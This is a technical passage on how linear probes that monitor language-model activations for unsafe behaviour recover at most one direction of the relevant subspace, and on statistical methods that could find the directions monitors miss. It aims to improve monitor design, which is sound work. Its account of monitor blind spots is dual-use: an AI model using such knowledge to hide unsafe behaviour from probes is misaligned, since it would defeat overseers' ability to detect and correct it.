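Rescaling can greatly change the angle between weight vectors. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but the same rescaling turns them into (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine of 0.98. Jiao and Anderson found that the directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly perpendicular in the coordinates they used. Standardising the activations, which gives every direction the same variance, could produce a very different cosine without changing what either score predicts.

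The choice of coordinates also affects principal components. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, which can move it from the last component to the first. Keeping only the leading components would then discard different information. But if the projection stays the same and only its weights are converted, its fibres contain the same activations in every coordinate system, so it loses the same information.

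## What does a single linear probe recover, and what does it miss?

A single linear probe has one weight vector, so it can recover at most one direction of the central subspace. If the activations satisfy the linearity condition, training puts that vector inside the subspace, whether or not the probe assumes the right formula for the unsafe probability. But the vector can be zero, even in some cases where the activation fully determines the label.

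### Why training finds a direction in the central subspace

Suppose that the columns of B span the central subspace and that X has mean zero. The linearity condition is that the average of X, given the coordinates B'X, is a linear function of them. Jin and Luo (2024), in *A unified generalization of inverse regression via adaptive column selection*, write it as

E(X | B'X) = ΣB(B'ΣB)⁻¹B'X,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of X, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair.

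For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If p depends only on x₁, the central subspace is the x₁ axis, and linearity means that x₂ averages 0.5x₁ at a given x₁. A probe with weights (2, 1) computes 2x₁ + x₂, which averages 2.5x₁ at a given x₁. The rest of the score, x₂ − 0.5x₁, is noise because it is unrelated to the label once x₁ is fixed.

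Removing this noise can't make the probe worse if its loss is convex, meaning that the loss at the average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses. Log loss, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex. To see why convexity is enough, group the cases that share both B'X and the label, and give every case in a group the group's average score. By Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity to any average, the expected loss does not rise:

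E[L(w'X + b, Y)] ≥ E[L(E(w'X | B'X) + b, Y)].

The inner average on the right does not involve Y, because Y is independent of X given B'X. By linearity it equals v'X, where

v = B(B'ΣB)⁻¹B'Σw.

A probe with weights v therefore does at least as well as one with weights w, and v lies in the central subspace. In the example, v is (2.5, 0) rather than (2, 0) because x₂ also carried some information about x₁.

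Log loss is strictly convex, so the replacement lowers it whenever w has a part outside the central subspace. The best weight vector must therefore lie inside that subspace. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved this kind of result for outcomes that depend on a single weighted sum. Suppose the unsafe probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 at some value of 2x₁ + x₂ and stays there. Logistic regression models this step as a smooth curve from 0 to 1, but under linearity its weights would still be proportional to (2, 1). A designer could then estimate how the unsafe probability actually varies with the score.

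Li and Duan also require that the expected loss has a minimum. On a training set, log loss has no minimum if a linear score separates the safe and unsafe examples perfectly, because scaling up that score's weights always lowers the loss. With 4,096 coordinates, such a score exists for almost any set of up to 4,097 examples. Developers therefore usually add a penalty on large weights, but Li and Duan's result can fail with that penalty.

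### Ordinary weight penalties can pull the probe away

With a penalty, the argument works only if replacing w with v doesn't raise the penalty. *Principal support vector machines for linear and nonlinear sufficient dimension reduction* (Li, Artemiou and Li, 2011) ensures this by penalising w'Σw, the variance of the score. This variance is the variance of the score's group averages plus the average variance within groups, so removing the noise lowers it. *Sufficient dimension reduction for feature matrices* (Lee, 2023) writes out this step for activations arranged as a matrix.

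In the example, changing the weights from (2, 1) to (2.5, 0) lowers this penalty from 7 to 6.25 but raises the ordinary penalty, the sum of the squared weights, from 5 to 6.25. A probe trained with the ordinary penalty may therefore keep some of the noise, and its weights can lie outside the central subspace.

As the ordinary penalty grows stronger, the weights of logistic regression shrink and their direction approaches the difference between the class means. In the example, that direction is (1, 0.5), because the mean of x₂ is half the mean of x₁ in each class. The resulting score has a correlation of 0.94 with x₁, so it loses little information about x₁. If x₂ had a standard deviation of 10 and the same correlation with x₁, the difference in means would point along (1, 5), and the score's correlation with x₁ would be only 0.51.

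Probes that use the difference in means as their weights, like some of Bajwa and Poesio's, have this problem however much data they are trained on. *WAQS* (2026), which uses probes to steer models, notes that the difference in means is the right direction for normally distributed classes if both have identity covariance, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable within each class.

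*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares a penalised logistic probe with a difference-in-means probe on medical question answering. The paper treats the difference-in-means probe as unpenalised and uses it to isolate the penalty's effect on the logistic probe. But a very strong penalty would give the logistic probe the same direction as the difference in means. Training the logistic probe with several penalty strengths would test the penalty's effect more directly.

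Li and colleagues show how to use the matched penalty with standard software. The designer transforms the activations to Z = Σ^(−1/2)X, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1, then trains with the ordinary penalty and converts the weights back. Scaling each coordinate separately is not enough, because in the example both coordinates already have variance 1. The transformation requires an estimate of Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 coordinates, and a sample estimate from 4,096 or fewer examples has no inverse. With much more data, the problem with the ordinary penalty shrinks anyway, provided the penalty stays fixed while the loss is summed over more examples.

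### Do activations satisfy the linearity condition?

If X is elliptically symmetric, the linearity condition holds exactly, as Li and colleagues note. Elliptical symmetry means that the surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids with the same centre and shape, as in a normal distribution. The condition also holds if the safe and unsafe activations form two normal clusters with the same covariance matrix. Then p is a logistic function of one weighted sum, so a linear probe with the right weights loses no information about p. If the two covariance matrices differ, the boundary between the classes is curved, and *WAQS* shows that a probe then needs quadratic terms.

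A curved relation between coordinates can break the condition. Suppose x₁ is standard normal, x₂ is x₁² − 1 plus independent standard normal noise, and behaviour is unsafe exactly when x₁ exceeds 1. Then x₁ alone ranks every unsafe case above every safe one. But x₂ also tends to be higher in unsafe cases, so a linear probe trained with squared error weights x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 3 to 1. The noise in x₂ then makes the probe score some safe cases above unsafe ones.

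Statisticians often regard linearity as a mild assumption when X has many coordinates, based on a 1993 result by Hall and Li. Under some regularity conditions, if X has many coordinates and a direction is chosen uniformly at random, the average of X given its coordinate in that direction is very likely to be close to linear in that coordinate. *On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data* (Leeb, 2013) extends this result.

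The central subspace depends on the label, though, so it is not a random choice. Leeb points out that methods for estimating it need the condition to hold for the projection onto that particular subspace. Training shapes a language model's activations, so there is little reason to treat the directions related to unsafe behaviour as random draws.

Steinberger and Leeb (2014), in *On conditional moments of high-dimensional random vectors given lower-dimensional projections*, extend the result to several directions and give explicit error bounds. They state that their methods can't settle whether the result holds for one fixed projection and one fixed distribution, which is what a monitor's designer would want to know. The bounds are also too loose to help at realistic sizes, because they shrink only with the logarithm of the number of coordinates. For one direction and 4,096 coordinates, the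 upper bound on the probability of a noticeable departure from linearity is above 2, even with the most favourable constants allowed. It could fall below 1 only with more than about 190 million coordinates. Steinberger and Leeb note that stronger assumptions about extreme values would improve the bounds dramatically.

Having many coordinates is a reason to expect approximate linearity, but it doesn't guarantee it for the direction that matters. Leeb recommends a diagnostic by Ker-Chau Li that starts from one direction and finds a second whose average depends least linearly on the first. A designer could use a trained probe's weights as the first direction.

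### A yes-or-no label gives at most one direction

Even if linearity holds, one linear probe can't recover a central subspace with two or more dimensions. Training a different kind of linear classifier doesn't remove this limit, because the limit comes partly from the label.

Sliced inverse regression, which Ker-Chau Li introduced in 1991, can recover several directions. It estimates the average activation for each value of the label, or for each slice of values if the label is continuous, whereas ordinary regression estimates the average label for each activation. It then multiplies each average by Σ⁻¹, and under linearity all the resulting vectors lie in the central subspace. With ten slices, they can span up to nine dimensions.

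A yes-or-no label has only two averages, μ₁ for unsafe cases and μ₀ for safe ones. Because X has mean zero overall, the two point in opposite directions, so the method returns a single direction,

Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

A linear probe trained with squared error and no penalty has weights in exactly this direction. Logistic regression may give a different direction if the central subspace has several dimensions, but it still gives only one direction.

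The principal support vector machine of Li and colleagues has the same limit. For a continuous outcome, it trains one linear classifier at each of several cut-offs and combines their weight vectors. A yes-or-no label can be split in only one way, so the method gives only one weight vector. Replacing the hinge loss with log loss or squared error, as *The R package psvmSDR* (2024) allows, does not change this. Shin, Wu and colleagues (2017) get further directions by varying the relative penalty on the two kinds of error (*Principal weighted support vector machines for sufficient dimension reduction in binary classification*).

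Shin and colleagues illustrate the limit with two simulations, each with 200 examples and three independent standard normal coordinates. In the first, the label depends on whether 2x₁ + x₂ plus a little noise is positive. Sliced inverse regression found this direction to within 0.12 radians, or about 7 degrees. In the second, the label depends on whether 2x₁ + log|x₂| plus the same noise is positive, so the central subspace is the plane of x₁ and x₂. Sliced inverse regression could recover only one of the plane's two directions.

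The probe misses the x₂ direction. Large positive and large negative values of x₂ both make a label of 1 more likely, so x₂ averages zero in both classes. At x₁ = 0.5, ignoring the noise, the label is 1 whenever |x₂| exceeds 0.37, which happens 71% of the time. A probe that uses only x₁ can't distinguish these cases from the other 29%.

That probe would still look good in an evaluation, since x₁ alone has an AUROC of about 0.94 by numerical integration. Using both coordinates would bring the AUROC close to 1, but a designer who saw only the 0.94 might attribute the remaining errors to label noise.

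### When the class means agree

In the second simulation, the probe can still use x₁, but a linear probe would have no signal if every direction that matters worked like x₂. Suppose X is standard normal and Y is 1 exactly when |x₂| exceeds 1.96, which happens in 5% of cases. The activation determines the label, and the central subspace is the x₂ axis.

Both classes are symmetric around zero, so their means are equal and sliced inverse regression returns the zero vector. Other linear probes do no better. By the Jensen argument, the best weights lie on the x₂ axis, at some point (0, c). Changing c to −c leaves the expected loss the same, so by convexity the loss at their average, the zero vector, is no higher. The best linear probe therefore gives every case a 5% probability of being unsafe, regardless of its activation.

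The spread of x₂ is very different in the two classes, however. If φ is the standard normal density, the variance of x₂ among unsafe cases is

1 + 2 × 1.96 × φ(1.96) / 0.05 ≈ 5.58.

Among safe cases it is about 0.76. A monitor that squared x₂ and raised the alarm above 3.84 would make no mistakes.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this failure in *LEACE*. The class means are equal if and only if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant under any convex loss. They say such data "linearly guard" the label. Unlike the earlier Jensen argument, this theorem doesn't assume linearity or a central subspace.

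If the class means are equal, no linear probe can beat a constant score. By Jensen's inequality within each class, a linear predictor's loss is at least what it would be if every activation were replaced by its class mean, and with equal means that replacement gives every case the same score. If the means differ, a linear probe can beat the best constant under log loss. At zero weights, with the constant set to predict the overall share of unsafe cases, π, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀). This isn't zero, so a small step along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss.

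Everything that linear predictors can use about a yes-or-no label therefore comes from the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. Belrose and colleagues use this to erase information, for instance to stop a classifier from relying on gender. Their method makes the two means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, and for a yes-or-no label it removes only one direction. After they applied it to the language model BERT's activations on short biographies, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

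*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to polynomial predictors. Some polynomial of degree at most N beats a constant exactly when the classes differ in the average of some product of up to N coordinates, repeats allowed. In the 1.96 example, the average of x₂² differs between the classes, so a quadratic probe can succeed.

Quadratic probes also fail on some labels. Suppose three coordinates are independent standard normals and the label is 1 when x₁x₂x₃ is positive. The two classes then have the same means, variances and covariances. They differ in the average of x₁x₂x₃, which is 0.51 in one class and −0.51 in the other, so a probe would need cubic terms to tell them apart.

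Quirke and Belrose also found neural networks that used such higher-order differences. They edited images so that all classes had the same means and covariances, and some modern image classifiers eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the edited images than on the originals. The edit differed by class, so it added new information about the labels, though no quadratic predictor could have used that information.

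For some labels, the difference in means seems to be enough. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained linear and quadratic probes on Pythia, a family of open language models, to distinguish singular from plural. The linear probes were at least as accurate as the quadratic ones at all three model sizes. However, the full quadratic probe was practical only for the smallest model, with 512 coordinates, and took 44 minutes to train. At 768 coordinates it had 296,000 parameters and did not converge, so for the larger models the paper compared linear probes only with simplified quadratic ones.

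### What chance performance leaves open

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the two classes have equal means. Suppose x₁ is 0 in all safe cases, while in unsafe cases it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so no linear predictor beats a constant under convex loss. But x₁ ranks 90% of unsafe cases above every safe one, so its AUROC is 0.9.

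Training with log loss would not find this score, because the rare cases at −9 cancel the benefit from the others. A fully trained logistic probe would give every case the same score, so its AUROC on the training data would be exactly 0.5, as He and colleagues point out. That result is evidence of equal means, but it doesn't rule out a useful weighted sum.

A score with an AUROC of 0.5 can still have a useful threshold. In the 1.96 example, x₂ has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because half of the unsafe cases rank above all the safe ones and half rank below them. But an alarm that goes off when x₂ exceeds 1.96 would catch half of the unsafe cases with no false alarms.

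Two classes can also have the same mean overall but different means within groups. He and colleagues applied LEACE to image embeddings, the vectors that vision models compute from images. In chest X-rays, they could still detect whether a patient had a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A similar problem could affect a monitor if unsafe cases had a higher x₁ than safe ones in chats but a lower x₁ in coding tasks. If the two differences cancelled, a single linear probe trained on x₁ from both kinds of task would learn nothing, although a separate probe for each could work.

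## How can the missing directions be estimated?

A linear probe finds at most one direction because it depends on a single difference between class means. Other methods find more directions by comparing how widely each class is spread, examining pairs of cases with the same label, or training several classifiers or a nonlinear one.

*Contour Regression* (Li, Zha and Chiaromonte, 2005) distinguishes two properties of a method for estimating directions, both defined for unlimited data. The method is unbiased if every direction it returns lies in the central subspace, and exhaustive if those directions also span that subspace. A monitor's designer needs an exhaustive method, because one that is only unbiased can leave out a direction that predicts unsafe behaviour.

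### Comparing the spread of the two classes

In the earlier example with a standard normal activation, behaviour was unsafe when |x₂| exceeded 1.96. The class means were equal, but x₂ had a variance of 5.58 in unsafe cases and 0.76 in safe ones. *Dimension Reduction in Binary Response Regression* (Cook and Lee, 1999) introduced the difference-of-covariances method, which uses this difference in variance. The designer standardises the activations, computes the covariance matrices Σ₁ for unsafe cases and Σ₀ for safe ones, and keeps the eigenvectors of Σ₁ − Σ₀ whose eigenvalues are clearly not zero. In the example, Σ₁ − Σ₀ has 5.58 − 0.76 = 4.82 in the diagonal entry for x₂ and zeros elsewhere, so the method returns the x₂ axis.

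Sliced average variance estimation, which Cook and Weisberg proposed in 1991, compares each class with the whole dataset instead. After standardising, the overall covariance is the identity matrix I, and the method takes the leading eigenvectors of

π(I − Σ₁)² + (1 − π)(I − Σ₀)²,

where π is the share of unsafe cases. This matrix also reflects differences in means. If the classes have equal covariances but different means, each class varies less than the whole dataset along the line between the means, so that direction appears too. With the difference of covariances, the designer has to add it separately.

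Both methods need the linearity condition and a second condition, that the covariance of X given its coordinates in the central subspace does not depend on those coordinates. *A New Covariance Estimator for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2019) calls this constant conditional variance. Suppose a third coordinate is x₃ = |x₂|e, where e is independent standard normal noise. Linearity holds because x₃ averages zero at every x₂, but the variance of x₃ grows with |x₂|. As a result, x₃ has the same variance as x₂ in each group, 5.58 in unsafe cases and 0.76 in safe ones. Both methods therefore rank the two equally, although x₃ adds no information once x₂ is known. A designer who kept only one direction could keep x₃ instead of x₂.

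Leeb showed that when X has many coordinates, the conditional variance is close to constant for most randomly chosen directions. As with linearity, this may not hold for the directions that predict unsafe behaviour.

Second-moment methods also miss labels that leave both means and covariances unchanged, such as the earlier label, which was 1 when x₁x₂x₃ was positive. This can't happen if X is normally distributed within each class, because the mean and covariance then determine the whole distribution. In that case, sliced average variance estimation is exhaustive, as Li, Zha and Chiaromonte note.

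### Directions along which the label stays the same

Contour regression looks for directions that a monitor can safely discard by comparing the activations of pairs of cases with similar outcomes (for a yes-or-no label, the same label). These pairs should differ less along relevant directions than along irrelevant ones. The method therefore averages (Z̃ − Z)(Z̃ − Z)' over the pairs, where Z and Z̃ are their standardised activations, and keeps the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

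In one of the paper's examples, the two labels are equally common, the class means are (0, −1) and (0, 1), and each class has an identity covariance matrix. Without standardising, the difference between two cases with the same label has variance 2 along both coordinates, so the method can't distinguish x₁ from x₂. The overall variance is 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so standardising leaves the variance of the difference at 2 along x₁ but reduces it to 1 along x₂, and the method correctly identifies x₂.

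Li, Zha and Chiaromonte prove that the method is exhaustive if X is elliptically symmetric and pairs with similar outcomes differ less along every relevant direction than along every irrelevant one. They tried many continuous outcomes numerically and never found a violation of the second condition. For a yes-or-no label, however, it is easy to construct one. The covariance of the differences is

2(π²Σ₁ + (1 − π)²Σ₀) / (π² + (1 − π)²).

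If the class means are equal and half of the cases are unsafe, Σ₁ and Σ₀ average to the identity, so the differences have variance 2 in every direction. This happens if X is standard normal and behaviour is unsafe when |x₂| exceeds 0.67.

With the cut-off at 1.96, only 5% of cases are unsafe, and the method works because the variance is 1.54 along x₂ and 2 elsewhere. When unsafe examples are rare, a designer might naturally discard most of the safe cases to balance the training set. Here, that would remove the difference in variance and hide x₂, the only direction that matters.

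### Training classifiers at many thresholds

The principal weighted support vector machine of Shin and colleagues varies the cost of each kind of error in five steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation and estimate the covariance matrix Σ.
2. Choose several thresholds t between 0 and 1. The paper's simulations use 20.
3. For each t, train a linear support vector machine with the penalty w'Σw. Errors on unsafe cases have weight 1 − t, and errors on safe cases have weight t.
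4. Sum the outer products of the resulting weight vectors: M = w₁w₁' + … + w_Hw_H'.
5. Keep the k eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues.

These error penalties are the same ones that made it best to raise the alarm whenever p(x) exceeded t, so each classifier approximates the boundary where p(x) = t. Under linearity, its weight vector lies in the central subspace. If the boundaries are not parallel, the weight vectors point in different directions.

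For example, when p(x) = σ(x₁ · exp(x₂)), the boundary at t = 0.5 is the line x₁ = 0, while the boundary at 0.9 is a curve that depends on x₂. Suppose the classifiers at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have weights (1, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1, −0.5). The sum of their outer products has eigenvalues 3 and 0.5, so its eigenvectors recover both directions. If all three had weights (1, 0), the second eigenvalue would be zero.

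Shin and colleagues applied the method to the earlier simulation with 200 observations, in which the label depends on 2x₁ + log|x₂| and the central subspace is a plane. They measured the error as the Frobenius distance between the projection matrices for the true and estimated subspaces, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. The error was 0.709 for sliced average variance estimation and 0.094 for their method. In three dimensions, these errors correspond to estimated planes tilted from the true plane by about 30 and 4 degrees.

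That comparison used a single simulated dataset with three coordinates. The advantage was smaller and less consistent in a larger study with 500 observations and ten coordinates, where the central subspace was again the plane of x₁ and x₂. The table gives average errors over 100 repetitions, where r is the square root of x₁² + x₂².

| The label is 1 when this, plus noise, is positive | Sliced average variance estimation | Principal weighted support vector machine |
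|---|---|---|
| x₁ / (0.5 + (x₂ + 1)²) | 1.29 | 0.75 |
| (x₁ + 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5)² | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| sin(x₁ / exp(x₂)) | 1.26 | 0.80 |
| x₁(x₁ + x₂ + 1) | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| r log r | 0.27 | 1.60 |

If an estimate got one direction right, an error of 0.75 would mean the other was off by 32 degrees, and an error of 1.02 would mean it was off by 46 degrees. So even where the new method did better, it often located the second direction only roughly.

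In the last row, it did little better than a randomly chosen plane, whose error would be about 1.8. The label there is symmetric around the origin, so favoring one side does not improve a linear classifier at any threshold. Sliced average variance estimation does well on this label because the classes differ in spread. Because the two methods fail on different labels, a designer could combine directions from both.

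Shin and colleagues also give a nonlinear version that handles the symmetric case, and *Deep Principal Support Vector Machines for Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks. Both methods produce nonlinear features rather than directions. For the last label in the table, the single feature x₁² + x₂² is enough, but a linear projection must keep two dimensions.

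### How many directions to keep

With finite data, noise makes most eigenvalues nonzero, so the designer has to decide how many are large enough to count. Shin and colleagues choose the number of directions m that maximises

ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ − ρ · m · ℓ₁ · log(n)/√n,

where ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of M in decreasing order, n is the number of examples and ρ is a tuning constant. Each further direction adds its eigenvalue and incurs a fixed cost. They prove that the chosen number is correct with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows.

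In a dataset of realistic size, the number of directions kept can depend heavily on ρ. If the eigenvalues are 3, 0.5 and 0.1 and n is 200, the penalty for each direction is about 1.12ρ. The rule then keeps one direction if ρ is 1, two if ρ is 0.1, and all three if ρ is 0.009, the value that the paper's tuning procedure selected for a dataset on breast tumours.

That dataset has 30 measurements for each of 569 patients, and the rule chose three directions. A simple classifier had a test error rate of 7.2% with all 30 measurements, and 5.2%, 5.1% and 5.3% with one, two and three directions. Reducing the dimension helped, but adding the second and third directions barely changed accuracy. They might still matter for a monitor that needs a low false-positive rate, since accuracy doesn't measure that rate.

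*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) makes a related calculation on a language model. It trains linear probes for different kinds of harm, stacks their weight vectors and counts how many dimensions account for 95% of the total squared singular values. One dimension was enough at every layer except the second-to-last. This resembles steps 4 and 5 of the algorithm, but the probes differ in their labels, not their error costs, so the result measures how similar the probes are. A 95% cut-off can also hide a relevant direction. If three classifiers had weights (1, 0.2), (1, 0) and (1, −0.2), the first dimension would account for 97% of the total, so the cut-off would exclude the second even if the label depended on x₂.

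### Reading the directions from a nonlinear predictor

If p(x) = g(B'x) and g is smooth, the gradient of p is B∇g(B'x), which lies in the central subspace at every activation. *Logistic lasso regression with nearest neighbors for gradient-based dimension reduction* (2024) uses this fact to estimate the subspace for yes-or-no labels. The usual approach is to average the outer product of the gradient with itself over many activations and keep the leading eigenvectors of that average.

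The outer product solves the problem of symmetric labels. If p rises smoothly with x₂², the gradient points up the x₂ axis when x₂ is positive and down when it is negative. The average gradient is zero, but the outer products are the same for both signs, so they don't cancel. The approach doesn't need the linearity condition either. But p is unknown, so the designer must first train a nonlinear predictor and use its gradients instead.

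Neural networks can estimate these directions more directly. In *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Xu and Yu (2025) study a network that first computes a linear projection B'x with k outputs and then applies a flexible nonlinear function. They prove that the projection with the lowest expected squared error spans the central mean subspace, which is the smallest subspace that preserves the average outcome given x, if this subspace exists and k equals its dimension.

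The proof uses the grouping loss. If the projection discards information about p, the network's squared error exceeds the unavoidable minimum by at least that loss. With the right projection, a large enough network can come as close to the minimum as desired, so the best network must use the right projection.

The central mean subspace can be smaller than the central subspace because it can leave out directions that affect only the variance of the outcome (Tang and Allen 2026, *RECAP*). For a yes-or-no label, the two subspaces are equal, because the probability of a yes, p, determines the label's whole distribution, including its variance p(1 − p). Xu and Yu assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere, which is false for such a label unless p(1 − p) is constant. But this part of their proof only requires the noise to average zero at every x.

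The result suggests starting nonlinear probes with a narrow linear layer, which makes it clear which directions the probe uses. The designer can widen this layer until the loss on new examples stops falling. An ordinary nonlinear probe often has hundreds of units in its first layer. Xu and Yu show that without the limit on width, the weights of the best network still span a space that contains the central mean subspace, but this space may be much larger than the subspace itself.

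These guarantees apply to the network with the lowest possible loss, which training may not find. They also require p to be continuous and every other subspace of the same dimension to have a clearly higher loss. In a simulation with six inputs and three relevant directions, the network's average subspace error fell from 0.64 with 200 examples to 0.08 with 1,000, while the error of sliced average variance estimation stayed near 1.7. In a noisier setting with ten inputs, the network did worse, with an error of 1.20 compared with 0.37 for sliced average variance estimation. All of these simulations used continuous outcomes and at most 30 inputs.

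On real weather data with 21 predictors, cross-validation selected an average width of 19.6, so the restricted network reduced the dimension only slightly. It still predicted temperatures better than an unrestricted network.

### Thousands of dimensions, few unsafe examples

Lin, Zhao and Liu (2015), in *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions*, show that under certain conditions, sliced inverse regression finds the right subspace as data accumulate if the ratio of dimensions to examples approaches zero. They also prove, for normal activations and one relevant direction, that if the ratio stays above zero, so does the expected angle between the estimated and true directions. Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Inverse Conditional Mean or Variance Independence*, show that a wider family of methods is consistent when the number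 of dimensions grows more slowly than the number of examples.

Probing studies are often far from this regime. *RAPTOR* (2026) notes that activations can have at least as many dimensions as there are labelled examples. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1 in each class, and the class means are 2 apart. The best linear score then has an AUROC of 0.92. The table shows the expected quality of a direction estimated from the difference in sample means.

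| Unsafe examples | Safe examples | Cosine with the true direction | AUROC on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

In the last row, collecting more safe examples would hardly help, because nearly all of the noise comes from the 100 unsafe ones.

Differences in spread are even harder to estimate. With 100 unsafe examples and 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, random-matrix theory predicts that the sample variance in some direction will be about 55 by chance. The unsafe variance of 5.58 in the earlier example would be too small to distinguish from this noise.

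Real activations vary more in some directions than others, which may make the problem easier. *PluriHarms* (2026) averaged a model's activations over each prompt and found that 119 principal components accounted for 95% of the variance across 4,096 dimensions. Part of this concentration may come from the number of prompts, since the averages from n prompts can't vary in more than n − 1 directions. The concentration also makes standardising the activations risky. The other 3,977 components have on average over 600 times less variance than the first 119, so standardising greatly magnifies any noise in them. Dropping them avoids this but could discard the signal.

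*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) shows how much this instability can matter. It separates harmful from safe prompts with linear discriminant analysis, which for two classes gives the same direction as sliced inverse regression. It mixes a multiple of the identity matrix into the covariance estimate to stabilise it. When data were scarce, omitting this step lowered the F1 score by up to 27 points. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught. With the step included, the method beat the plain difference in means by only 0.5 to 0.8 points. Mixing in more of the identity matrix pulls the direction towards the difference in means, which reduces the benefit of using the covariance.

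Statisticians often handle a shortage of examples by assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few coordinates matter. Lin and colleagues first select the coordinates whose averages vary most with the outcome. Shin and colleagues' method doesn't work directly when there are more dimensions than examples, so they suggest first selecting coordinates whose distributions differ between the classes. This would drop a coordinate that contained only the disturbance affecting another coordinate, as in the earlier example, because its distribution is the same in both classes. Sparsity also depends on the coordinate system, and there is no general reason for unsafe behaviour to depend on only a few of the coordinates in which a model stores its activations.

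The minimum number of examples also depends on how the label relates to the activation. For standard normal activations with d coordinates, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, prove that a broad class of efficient algorithms needs on the order of d or d^(k/2) examples, whichever is larger, and give an algorithm that achieves this. The exponent k is 1 if the label changes the average activation along every relevant direction, and 2 if some directions appear only through variances or covariances. For the label that depends on the sign of x₁x₂x₃, k is 3. With 4,096 coordinates, the first two cases need on the order of 4,096 examples and the third about 262,000, ignoring constant factors, which could be large.

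Their algorithm finds directions in stages, treating those it has already found as part of the label. This can reduce k. For example, unsafe cases might have a higher x₂ than safe cases when x₁ is positive and a lower x₂ when x₁ is negative, so that the average x₂ is the same for safe and unsafe cases overall. Once the algorithm has found x₁, it can compare safe and unsafe cases with similar values of x₁ and detect x₂ from a difference in means.

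*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradients can reveal the right directions while the predictor is still inaccurate. The theorem covers polynomial outcomes with normally distributed noise and coordinates that are independently −1 or 1. The low-degree part of the polynomial, which the predictor learns first, has to involve every relevant direction. Since a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, finding two or more directions requires at least the quadratic part. In the theorem, this takes more than d² examples for d coordinates, or about 17 million when d is 4,096. Most safety datasets are therefore too small for the guarantee to apply, although the method may work with fewer examples.

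Methods based on linear classifiers or class covariances also need the linearity condition. In *On almost Linearity of Low Dimensional Projections from High Dimensional Data*, Hall and Li (1993) extend their result on random directions to sets of several random directions, and show how to estimate from data how far a typical direction departs from linearity. A designer could compute this estimate for a model's activations. A low value would be reassuring, but the estimate is an average over random directions, so the departure could still be large in the central subspace.

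### Attempts on language models

No published study appears to have estimated a central subspace for unsafe behaviour in a language model. The closest work, *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), applies a gradient method to the activations of Llama and Gemma models. At each layer, the method trains a kernel predictor, which labels a case from the labels of similar cases, and computes the average outer product of the predictor's gradients. It then redefines similarity so that differences along influential directions count more, and repeats these steps. The leading eigenvectors of the final matrix give several directions per layer, and a second predictor combines the activations' projections onto them.

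Whether the gradient method outperformed linear probes depended on the dataset. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents, the gradient method's best single layer had an F1 score of 0.85 in Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.73 for logistic regression and 0.67 for linear regression. On ToxicChat, a set of toxic user messages, the better of the two linear probes beat the gradient method in all three models, for example by 0.73 to 0.69 in Llama-3.3-70B. On a test of truthfulness, the scores were nearly equal.

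Beaglehole and colleagues aimed to improve detection and did not test whether their directions were sufficient. The higher score on AgentHarm could arise because unsafe requests depend on several directions, or because of a curved relation along a single direction. The ToxicChat scores do not show that one direction is enough, because a nonlinear predictor can score lower than a linear one just because it has too few training examples.

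## Which directions do the monitors in use leave out?

To check which safety-relevant directions a monitor discards, researchers need an estimate of the central subspace for unsafe behaviour. Without one, they can still study the cases that monitors miss, and compare monitors that read different tokens or combine them differently. Low variance doesn't make a direction safe to discard, because the directions that the leading principal components leave out can contain nearly all of the signal.

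### Variance is a poor guide

Suppose, in a variant of the earlier disturbance example, that y is 1 in unsafe cases and −1 in safe ones, both equally common, and that an activation has two coordinates:

x₁ = y + n + e and x₂ = n.

The disturbance n and the noise e are independent and normal, with mean zero and variances 9 and 1, respectively. Across all cases, x₁ has variance 11, x₂ has variance 9, and their covariance is 9. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues of about 19.1 and 0.9, so the first principal component accounts for 95% of the variance.

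If a score is normally distributed within each of two classes, with standard deviation s in both and means that differ by m, its AUROC is Φ(m / (s√2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table applies this formula to four directions.

| Direction | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Share of variance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | (0.75, 0.67) | 95% | 0.60 |
| Difference of class means | (1, 0) | 55% | 0.67 |
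| Second principal component | (0.67, −0.75) | 5% | 0.91 |
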